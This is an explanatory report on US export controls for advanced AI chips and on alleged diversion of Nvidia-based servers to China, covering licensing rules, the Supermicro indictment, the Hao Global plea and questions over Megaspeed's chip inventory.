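# Chip smuggling and trusted data centres in the UAE and India under US AI export controls

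## What the United States restricts, and why third countries matter

The United States restricts exports of advanced artificial-intelligence (AI) chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models. The restrictions began in October 2022 and mainly target China. Chinese companies want the chips, and US officials fear that China's armed forces would benefit from them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. They are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. BIS applies the rules mainly through licences, each of which permits a particular shipment or transfer.

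Restricted chips still reach China. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told senators on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This is called diversion, which means moving a lawfully sold chip to a buyer, place or use that the rules forbid. Diversion tends to go through third countries because sellers can often ship there without a licence, or with one that is easier to get. Those countries also want the chips for themselves. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and India both plan large data centres full of American chips, so Washington must decide which buyers there to trust.

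### From the chip designer to the data centre

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work in training or running a model. Nvidia's H100 and its successor the H200, which has more and faster memory, are the usual reference points in the rules. Nvidia designs its chips in California but does not manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the H200 in Taiwan, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

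A bare chip is of little use to a data centre. Manufacturers mount the chips, commonly eight at a time, in an AI server, a metal case that also holds ordinary processors, memory, cooling and fast network links. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and costs several hundred thousand dollars, so a single lorry can carry servers worth millions of dollars.

Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, including the American company Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, which Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) describes as an Nvidia customer. The server maker sells the finished machines to a data-centre operator, or to a distributor who resells them. The operator may use the servers itself or rent them out remotely, as cloud companies do. By then the hardware may have changed hands three or four times, and each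 seller knows its own buyer better than it knows that buyer's customers. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* (2026) says the chips are hard to track because Nvidia does not sell directly to every data centre that uses them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly blamed a "very complicated" supply chain when he spoke to senators, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). This explanation is convenient for Nvidia, but its description of the supply chain is accurate.

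### How a licence requirement arises

The EAR cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties inside a foreign country. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover many goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. A server with Taiwanese-made chips, assembled in Taiwan and sold by a Singaporean distributor, can therefore still need permission from the US government.

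Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its end user and its end use. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, which classifies the most capable AI chips as 3A090 and the computers that contain them as 4A090. The same chip may need a licence for one country but not for another. The end user is the party that finally receives and uses the item, and BIS restricts sales to companies on its blacklist, certain military bodies, and firms with headquarters in particular countries. Some end uses, such as work on missiles or nuclear weapons, can also trigger a licence requirement. A seller has to meet the rules on all four, so a sale may be restricted because of the buyer even when the destination is not.

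The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts destinations into Country Groups, listed in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Group A contains members of the international export-control regimes and other partners, and its subgroup A:5 is among the most favoured. Group D covers countries of concern: D:1 for national security, D:2 for nuclear matters, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. China is in D:5 and most of the other D subgroups. Macau is not in D:5, so the chip rules name it separately and treat it like China. A country can be in several groups at once. Israel, for example, is in both A:6 and D:4.

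BIS drew up these lists without AI in mind, but later reused them to separate countries that could buy AI chips freely from those that could not. As a result, a government's standing on missile technology came to affect its access to data-centre hardware.

Some sales that need a licence can still go ahead. BIS reviews some applications case by case and others under a "presumption of denial", which in practice means the applicant should expect a refusal. There are also licence exceptions, which are standing permissions for sales that meet set conditions. The government learns who the buyer is from the application, so the application matters even when BIS would approve it. Where no licence requirement applies, only the seller assesses the buyer.

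### Measuring a chip

BIS ranks chips by total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, meaning the number of binary digits that each number in the calculation takes up. The H100, in its version for large servers, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

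The H100 runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers, at about 989.5 trillion operations a second, and 989.5 × 16 again gives 15,832. Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip's score from depending on which bit length the seller quotes. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip over zeros, but BIS does not count that one. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the strictest class, 3A090.a, and the H100's score is more than three times that threshold.

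People often estimate computing power in H100-equivalents, a looser unit that expresses capacity as the number of H100s that would supply it. By TPP alone, an H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, since the two chips calculate at the same speed and differ in memory. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and counts as roughly 2.3. A shipment of 1,000 B200s is therefore about 2,300 H100-equivalents, so the same estimate can look more than twice as large in H100-equivalents as in number of chips.

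### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The first broad controls, which BIS released on 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips for China, computers containing them, and equipment for making advanced chips. Originally, the controls applied to a chip only if both its processing speed and the speed of its links to other chips were above set thresholds. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, that had slower links but much the same processing speed.

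A year later BIS closed that gap in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the link-speed test. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries: those in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless they were also in A:5 or A:6. The extension brought in much of the Middle East and Central Asia, as well as Vietnam. BIS was now asking for licences from countries it did not regard as adversaries, largely because chips might pass through them. (A plan of January 2025 for worldwide licensing, the AI Diffusion Rule, never came into force in practice.)

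In January 2026 the United States loosened its policy towards China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, as does AMD's MI325X, but Nvidia's B200 does not.

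Under the relaxation, the total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed half the total that American customers have received. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay any American order, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of those who will rent the chips remotely from China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The relaxation also applies only to exports from the United States, so an H200 made in Taiwan must pass through the United States on its way to China. AsiaOne notes that the arrangement put a 25% tariff on chips taking that route.

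In July 2026 the Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). By then the obstacle was largely Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology and restricts H200 imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries in August, under import permits that China issued one by one.

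Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive at the time, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping them, but gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The US government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. AsiaOne relays reports that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. If the $2.4 billion had covered those 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the price of an H200, so either Nvidia booked most of those sales in another period or the count is too high.

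As of early December 2026, there is a legal route for exporting the H200 and weaker chips to China, but Nvidia is not using it. Licence applications for stronger chips still face a presumption of denial.

### Smuggling, buying abroad and renting abroad

Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, opened Huang's hearing with a complaint about "chip smuggling, third country intermediaries, and remote access workarounds" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Press reports often group these together too. But a Chinese company can gain use of a restricted chip in three distinct ways, and US law has treated each differently.

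Smuggling is the simplest way around the controls. Someone buys servers for a permitted destination, such as Malaysia, and then physically moves them into China without a licence. This has been illegal for as long as the controls have existed. An intermediary in a third country often makes the first sale look ordinary.

A Chinese company can also buy the chips abroad and keep them there. A Chinese internet firm might, for example, set up a Malaysian subsidiary that buys servers for a data centre in Malaysia. The chips never enter China, but the sale has needed a licence since 17 November 2023, because the requirement depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, not on where the buyer is located. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later moved this requirement into the Diffusion Rule, and when it announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, sellers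 began to doubt that they still needed a licence. A year later, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the older requirement had applied all along. The January 2026 relaxation did not extend to such buyers, so a request for H200s from the parent company in Shanghai can get a case-by-case review, while the same request from its Malaysian subsidiary faces a presumption of denial.

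Through renting, or remote access, a developer in China can use chips without buying them, by paying a Malaysian or American operator that owns the servers. The EAR developed around the movement of goods, and for years BIS had no licence requirement specifically for this kind of business. It introduced one on 19 November 2026, for chips going to data centres that supply Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in aggregate. That threshold, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), equals about 758 H100s.

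The difference also matters for enforcement. An inspector who counts the servers in a Malaysian data centre may find that some are missing, but the count would not reveal a hidden Chinese parent company or who logs in, because in both cases every server is in its documented location.

### Where the UAE and India stand

The UAE was in country groups D:3 and D:4 until July 2026, so the 2023 extension required a licence for AI chips sent there. BIS then moved it to A:5 but kept the chip licence requirement for everyone there except the UAE government and a list of approved companies (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026).

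India has been in A:5 since August 2018, when the Bureau of Industry and Security added it, citing India's entry into three of the four international export-control regimes and its status as a Major Defense Partner (*U.S.-India Major Defense Partners*, 2018). India is also in none of the D groups. An Indian company can therefore generally buy H100s without a licence, but the Indian subsidiary of a Chinese company cannot.

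## The Supermicro case: servers allegedly diverted through a front company

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment alleging that a buyer in Southeast Asia ordered servers and brokers smuggled them on to China. The buyer, which prosecutors call only Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say a co-founder of the manufacturer directed the orders. They do not name the manufacturer, but Supermicro has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor.

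### The defendants

The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes charges against three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, 71, co-founded Supermicro, sat on its board and was its senior vice-president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, 53, was a general manager in the company's Taiwan office, though Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) lists him as a sales manager. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, 44, was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Agents arrested Liaw and Sun in California, but Chang remains a fugitive.

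Each man faced three conspiracy charges: to violate the Export Control Reform Act (the statute behind the EAR), to smuggle goods out of the United States, and to defraud the US government. To prove conspiracy, prosecutors must show that a defendant knowingly joined an agreement to break the law, even if he never shipped a server himself.

Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro or Nvidia. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a charge against the company would be normal in such a case. Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote that the men had deceived the company. Prosecutors largely agree, alleging that the defendants lied to Supermicro's compliance staff. But Liaw sat on the board, so by that account one of Supermicro's own directors was deceiving its compliance staff. The company had also broken export-control rules before (Fortune, 2026).

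Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) adds that these were the original three counts and obstruction of justice. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond. Patel reports that Liaw's trial has been moved from November 2026 to March 2027. The court postponed it after his lawyer disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Supermicro that might matter to the defence.

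On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one, and announced it in the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The new indictment adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, 52, the owner of a Chinese electronics company. It alleges that he ordered servers on behalf of customers in China and of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Of the four men charged in the case, one has admitted guilt, one is awaiting trial and two, including Shao, are fugitives.

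### How the orders, delivery and resale fitted together

According to the prosecutors, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and they told executives at Company-1 what to order. Company-1 then allegedly sent Supermicro purchase orders, along with false documents that presented Company-1 as the end user.

According to the indictment, Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and then delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors also say the defendants discussed quantities and Chinese delivery addresses in encrypted messages. If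 so, Company-1 was not an ordinary customer that later sold off spare stock.

The front company mattered because the need for a licence depends on who the buyer is and where it is. The Justice Department says that neither the defendants nor Supermicro ever had a licence for sales to China. Prosecutors have not named Company-1's country, but if it was one such as Malaysia or Thailand, a sale to a genuine local buyer needed no licence. Supermicro could then decide whether to sell without BIS approval, based on what it believed about Company-1.

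The resale price explains why brokers would take the risk. The research group Epoch AI, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts prices on China's grey market at perhaps 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. At those prices, $510 million worth of servers would sell for about $765 million to $1 billion. Prosecutors say Supermicro's salesmen wanted to drive sales and revenue. In a July 2025 text message quoted in Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), Liaw allegedly told Shao that Supermicro was starting to take orders for a new allocation and asked, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" At eight chips per server, that would be 2,048 chips.

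### The $2.5 billion and the $510 million

Prosecutors specifically say that about $510 million worth of servers assembled in the United States were diverted to China in roughly three weeks, between late April and mid-May 2025. That is a fifth of the $2.5 billion that Company-1 paid Supermicro for servers over the two years. News reports often say that the defendants smuggled the full $2.5 billion worth to China, which is a broader claim than prosecutors have made.

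The rest is less certain, but the indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, alleges that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers and that "most of the servers it ordered at the direction of the defendants" went to China. "Most" means more than half, so Epoch AI's model assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth arrived. The lower figure is more than twice $510 million, but it is based on one word in an untested indictment, while the $510 million is tied to specific dates.

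The indictment's totals are in dollars, but the export rules are about computing power. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, by assuming half the chips were B200s. A different mix would change the result considerably.

### What the audits and inspections found

A seller's due diligence normally starts with paperwork. The seller screens the buyer against government blacklists, obtains a signed statement of who will use the goods and where, and considers whether the order makes sense for that buyer. With large orders, it may also visit afterwards. BIS makes its own visits, called end-use checks, either before it grants a licence or after delivery. In the checks after delivery, called post-shipment verifications, an official looks for the goods at the address in the documents.

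The paperwork raised suspicion fairly early. As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive. One problem was that Company-1 needed a data centre with enough space and electricity to run hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers. Prosecutors say that Chang and others responded with false leases, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to manage what auditors could see. Liaw allegedly pressed the compliance staff to "speed up their compliance review".

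Supermicro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025. Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China and that the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for the Commerce Department's post-shipment verification visit in December. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing it. The Justice Department did not say whether the replicas fooled the inspectors.

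Even an honest and careful inspector can be fooled by this kind of inspection, because counting boxes in a warehouse and comparing serial numbers with a list shows only that labelled boxes are there. Switching on a random sample would be a much better test, since a working AI server draws up to about ten kilowatts and answers commands over a network, and a replica can do neither. The warehouse itself was a warning sign, because AI chips lose value quickly as newer ones come out, and few genuine customers would leave thousands of new servers in boxes.

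A hold on one customer also does little if the same people can order under another name. Supermicro stopped dealing with Megaspeed in about late February 2025, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which draws on the new indictment. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not get through the company's compliance process. Liaw then allegedly asked him to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and wrote that the real buyer was Megaspeed. (Company-1 appears to be a different company from Megaspeed, in Epoch AI's reading.)

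Prosecutors have not said publicly what first drew the government's attention to Company-1. It was most likely the gap between the company's size and its orders, because that gap had already worried Supermicro's staff and the indictment relies on it heavily. But an informant or an intercepted shipment may have come first.

It is also unclear how long the government took to act. Epoch AI mentions "a long gap" between a BIS hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 and the indictment, but doesn't date the hold. Prosecutors brought charges ten months after the shipments of April and May 2025, seven months after Supermicro's audit and about three months after the Commerce Department's visit. Even the audit, in August, came too late to stop the $510 million worth of servers. In December 2026 the attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that the investigation had been running "for over a year", so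 it began no later than about the time of the Commerce Department's visit. The inspectors may therefore have gone to the warehouse because investigators already had doubts.

### Why each seller sees only part of the chain

*Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, treats the case as evidence that companies cannot police themselves. That is partly right. Supermicro had the means to notice the problem, since its compliance staff suspected the correct customer. But the people who wanted the sale outranked those who doubted it, and blocking a good customer costs the company money.

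A second set of charges from March 2026 involves a customer check that worked. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) describes an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million, for which the buyers falsely certified that nothing would go to China. The stated customer was in Thailand. The Californian company that made the chips for 600 of the servers tried to verify this customer but could not, and the purchase fell through. The Justice Department says that one of the defendants tried to order 500 more servers a few months later in the name of a second Thai company, and that this deal also failed.

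The chip designer stopped the sale even though it was two steps away from the supposed Thai customer. Chip designers do not examine every order this closely, though, and a site visit does not always prevent diversion. Epoch AI relays a report about a broker whose $120 million order was so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the installation in person. Epoch AI still lists the 2,400 chips in that order among those diverted to China.

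Each seller usually checks only its own customer and can truthfully say that this customer passed. The false statement usually comes from the last customer on paper, who deals with only one of the sellers. Kozlowskyj similarly argues that end-user certificates are only as reliable as the independent check behind them. Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct the chain of sales from other records. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, traced likely routes into China by combining Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and company records. BIS could do the same, but this method finds shipments after they have arrived.

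BIS has few people abroad to make its own checks. In 2024 it had about a dozen export control officers worldwide, posted at American embassies and consulates, and a single officer in Singapore covered most of Southeast Asia as well as Australia. Congress has since raised the bureau's budget, so there may be more officers now. Agents who fly out from the United States and commercial staff at embassies also make some of the checks. Together, all these staff complete more than a thousand checks a year, but these cover every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts, and BIS generally needs the host government's co-operation to make them.

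Heavy penalties are meant to make up for the small chance of an inspection. Conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison, and the two other conspiracy charges carry up to five years each. BIS can also act without a criminal court. It can bar a company from trading in American goods, and it can fine the company without proving intent. The fine can be up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, or more than $1 billion for $510 million worth of servers. These powers work best against companies with something to lose in the United States. A front company in Southeast Asia can close, and Chang and Shao have so far avoided arrest by staying abroad.

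Prosecutors are still finding new cases. In October 2026, agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers (Justice Department, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026).

### Hao Global: a case that ended in a plea

Most public information about the Supermicro case comes from prosecutors, whose claims no jury has tested. In a separate case, Hao Global, a small Texas company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and illegal exports. Prosecutors said that Hsu and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers. They also traced more than $50 million in payments back to China.

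A guilty plea makes the evidence stronger, because a judge can accept it only if facts support it and the defendant admits to them. Epoch AI cites the plea agreement for a count of 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. No one outside the Supermicro investigation has both a chip count and a model for Company-1. Other cases in Epoch AI's list imply a price of about $25,000 per H100, so the 1,776 chips would be worth some $44 million. That is little more than a quarter of the headline figure of $160 million, which also includes attempted smuggling.

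If the Supermicro figures shrank in the same proportion, about $700 million worth of servers would have reached China. There is no particular reason to expect that, since the indictment alleges that most of the servers arrived. Still, the comparison is a reason not to treat the $2.5 billion figure as established.

Sun's plea makes it hard to maintain that there was no conspiracy, but it does not prove Liaw's guilt. A jury may not treat one defendant's plea as evidence against another, although Sun could testify. To convict Liaw of the export charge, prosecutors will have to show that he knew the servers were going to China and that sending them there was illegal. His alleged message naming Megaspeed as the real buyer behind the Japanese order would only partly help them, because Megaspeed is Singaporean and the message, as reported, does not mention China.

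## The Megaspeed case: counting the chips of a cloud company

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 chips, but when Nvidia inspected the company's sites, Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000. US officials suspect that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. The company denies this, and prosecutors have not charged it with any offence.

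### How Megaspeed grew

Megaspeed started in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). It was originally the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company, which sold it to a firm in the British Virgin Islands. Huang Le, a Chinese businesswoman better known as Alice Huang, controlled that firm. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) describes her as Megaspeed's founder. She is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

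In November 2023 her firm sold Megaspeed to a Singaporean shell company whose owner, Tan Yong Peng, is now Megaspeed's chief executive. Four days after the sale, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner.

That same month, the licence requirement for buyers with a Chinese parent company took effect. Megaspeed could buy chips for Malaysia without a licence if Tan's company was its real owner, but if a Chinese company still owned it, unlicensed sales were illegal even when every chip stayed in Malaysia. The US government is therefore investigating who owns Megaspeed as well as where its chips went.

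Official titles are a poor guide to who ran the company. Alice Huang was managing director for eight months, until late 2023, but Megaspeed now says that she had no role after August 2025, which implies that she had one until then. *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Singapore authorities say she downplayed her role.

It is also unclear who paid for the chips. Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. In 2024 its assets grew from $33 million to $3 billion, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million. A company normally records servers it buys with cash as investment in its cash-flow statement, but Megaspeed's statement for 2024 lists only $844,555 of investment. Someone else probably financed most of the hardware, perhaps a supplier offering credit or a leasing company, but Megaspeed has not explained who.

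The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* used trade records to show that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary quickly bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia products. Most came from the American branch of a Chinese company that the US government had sanctioned for supplying China's military. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* identifies the branch as Aivres Systems, a Californian arm of the server maker Inspur.

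Megaspeed had a lawful reason to buy so many chips. It rents them to Alibaba and other customers, and when it was building up its stock, US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips outside China. Having many Chinese customers is therefore not evidence of smuggling.

### What the gap of 50,000 chips could mean

The import figure comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records that the firm Big Trade Data compiled and Bloomberg used in a December 2025 investigation. According to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, the 136,000 chips were worth at least $4.6 billion, and more than half were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Bloomberg compared the imports with what Nvidia had seen at Megaspeed's data centres and found a difference of "tens of thousands" of chips, as Ben's Bites'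 *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory* reports.

If Nvidia's count was 86,000, the gap is 50,000 chips, or more than a third of the imports. At the average import price of about $34,000 per chip, those chips would be worth $1.7 billion.

Bloomberg found no clear evidence that Megaspeed had illegally moved chips to China. Smuggling is the obvious suspicion because restricted chips sell at a large premium there, but a gap between two totals can't show where the missing chips are.

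Many of them may not have been installed yet. A data centre needs power and cooling before it can run new servers, and those can take many months to arrange. Nvidia began shipping Blackwells in quantity only around the start of 2025, so most of Megaspeed's chips had been in the region for less than a year. The customs total also runs to November 2025, so it would include any chips that landed after Nvidia's last visit. But this explanation gets weaker with time, because a company that rents out chips earns nothing from servers in a warehouse.

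The totals could also be wrong. Customs records list shipments, so Bloomberg had to estimate how many chips each contained, from eight in an ordinary server to 72 in a full rack. The average price of about $34,000 per chip is plausible for a mixture of H100s and Blackwells in finished servers, so Bloomberg probably did not badly overestimate the number of chips per shipment. But the average price would not reveal double counting. A server that went to Malaysia and then to Indonesia could appear in both countries' records, which would inflate the total value and the number of chips equally.

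An inspector could resolve most of this uncertainty by checking serial numbers. The companies that sold servers to Megaspeed should have lists of what they shipped, which the inspector could compare with the machines in the data centres and warehouses. The comparison would immediately reveal duplicates. The inspector could also examine the servers in storage and switch on a sample to rule out replicas like those alleged in the Supermicro case. Any unmatched serial numbers on the lists would belong to servers that Megaspeed had received but could not produce.

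Electricity bills would also help. At about ten kilowatts for an eight-chip server, 50,000 working chips would draw some 60 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But low consumption would show only that the chips were not running in Malaysia or Indonesia, and they could be in storage or in China.

### The chips in Shanghai

In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a Shanghai data centre with ties to Alice Huang contained restricted Nvidia chips. A Chinese company she founded had allegedly obtained H800, H100 and H200 chips installed there, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* (2026).

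The H800s prove little by themselves, because Nvidia could sell that chip in China without a licence until late 2023. The H100s and H200s are harder to explain, because Nvidia has needed a licence to sell the H100 in China since 2022 and the H200 since its launch.

Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that the site, called the Yangtze River Delta Project, had Blackwell chips as well. The evidence came from loan documents, in which a company called Shanghai Shuoyao pledged a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) notes that such a rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and that Jensen Huang once claimed these systems were too big to smuggle.

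Another company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server at the site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. It also listed 32 servers with H200 chips, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). At eight chips per server, that would be 256 H200s. Kezhan took out the loan before a January 2026 rule made it easier to get a licence to send H200s to China, so that rule can't explain how the chips got there.

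The loan documents are fairly good evidence because the borrowers had no obvious reason to invent illegal hardware, though a dishonest borrower might exaggerate its collateral. Reporters also entered the GB300 rack's serial number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte had built it. This confirms that the rack exists, but the loan documents are the only evidence that it is in Shanghai.

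None of this shows that the chips came from Megaspeed. Shuoyao acknowledged doing business with Megaspeed, telling Bloomberg that their ties were "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". But Gigabyte would not say who first bought the rack, and Stan reports that the rack's route into China is unclear. The GB300 rack and the 32 H200 servers together hold only 328 chips, less than 1% of the gap of 50,000.

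The evidence does not identify Gigabyte's customer. The EAR require companies to keep records of such sales for five years, so US investigators could ask for the customer's name. Nvidia could also check whether the serial number matches any it recorded at Megaspeed's sites. A match would show that a rack had left Megaspeed's data centre for China. If the rack had never belonged to Megaspeed, the Shanghai finding would still be evidence of smuggling, but by someone else.

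### What Jensen Huang told the Senate

Nvidia's account of its inspections became more cautious within five weeks. On 29 October 2026, Jensen Huang said of Megaspeed, "We've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one" (ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026)). GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip Nvidia makes. Huang added that he thought the US government had counted them too.

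On 3 December, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked Jensen Huang at a Senate Banking Committee hearing whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had transferred chips to China. Huang replied that Nvidia visits the sites and compares the inventory in the data centre with what it shipped. He said Nvidia had found no evidence to support the claims, according to the edited transcript in Decoding Fox News' *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (2026). But when Van Hollen asked whether Nvidia had also checked the affiliates, Huang said, "We are learning about the affiliates through media reports, just as you are". He said Nvidia would look into the Blackwell chips in Shanghai and had reached no conclusions about them.

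Nvidia's count and the customs records could both be correct. Nvidia depends partly on server makers and resellers to know which chips are Megaspeed's. If Megaspeed obtained servers through someone else's order, those servers could be missing from Nvidia's list, and Nvidia would still find every chip on it. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege such an attempt, in which a Japanese company was to order more than 1,000 servers for Megaspeed. Those servers would contain about 8,000 chips, which could explain only part of the gap.

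In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China or would do so. He denied that Nvidia knew about diversion, but left open whether it happened. He wrote that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, but acknowledged that recent reports raised further questions.

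Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said it was apparent to most of the senators that Megaspeed had diverted chips. Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, said that Huang had lied about counting every chip, "unless he counted with his eyes closed" (Decoding Fox News). Both went further than the public evidence, which does not trace the Shanghai chips to Megaspeed.

Senator Ruben Gallego raised the question of ownership and said that Nvidia had eventually put Megaspeed on a list of companies it would not sell to. Jensen Huang replied that the listing was "not because of ownership", and that he remembered Megaspeed as a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner (Decoding Fox News). He also said he had never heard of the holding company through which Alice Huang had owned Megaspeed in 2023. If Nvidia's compliance staff did not know of it either, they had missed a previous owner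 who was the founder of one of their largest customers in the region.

Huang's personal life is relevant mainly because it created a conflict of interest. He testified that he had a sexual relationship with Alice Huang from late 2024 until late 2025 or early 2026. During that period, Megaspeed was importing chips and US agents were investigating it. US officials believe she worked for Chinese intelligence. He said he had not known of any such link, that he gave her no confidential information and that his sales staff managed the account. Even so, an employee who doubted Megaspeed would have been questioning a customer who could call the chief executive directly. Alice Huang did so at least once, to ask why the Singapore authorities were holding her.

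Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice-president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee to oversee export controls. The company has also developed software, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling. These measures may improve future checks, but they don't resolve questions about the chips Megaspeed has already received.

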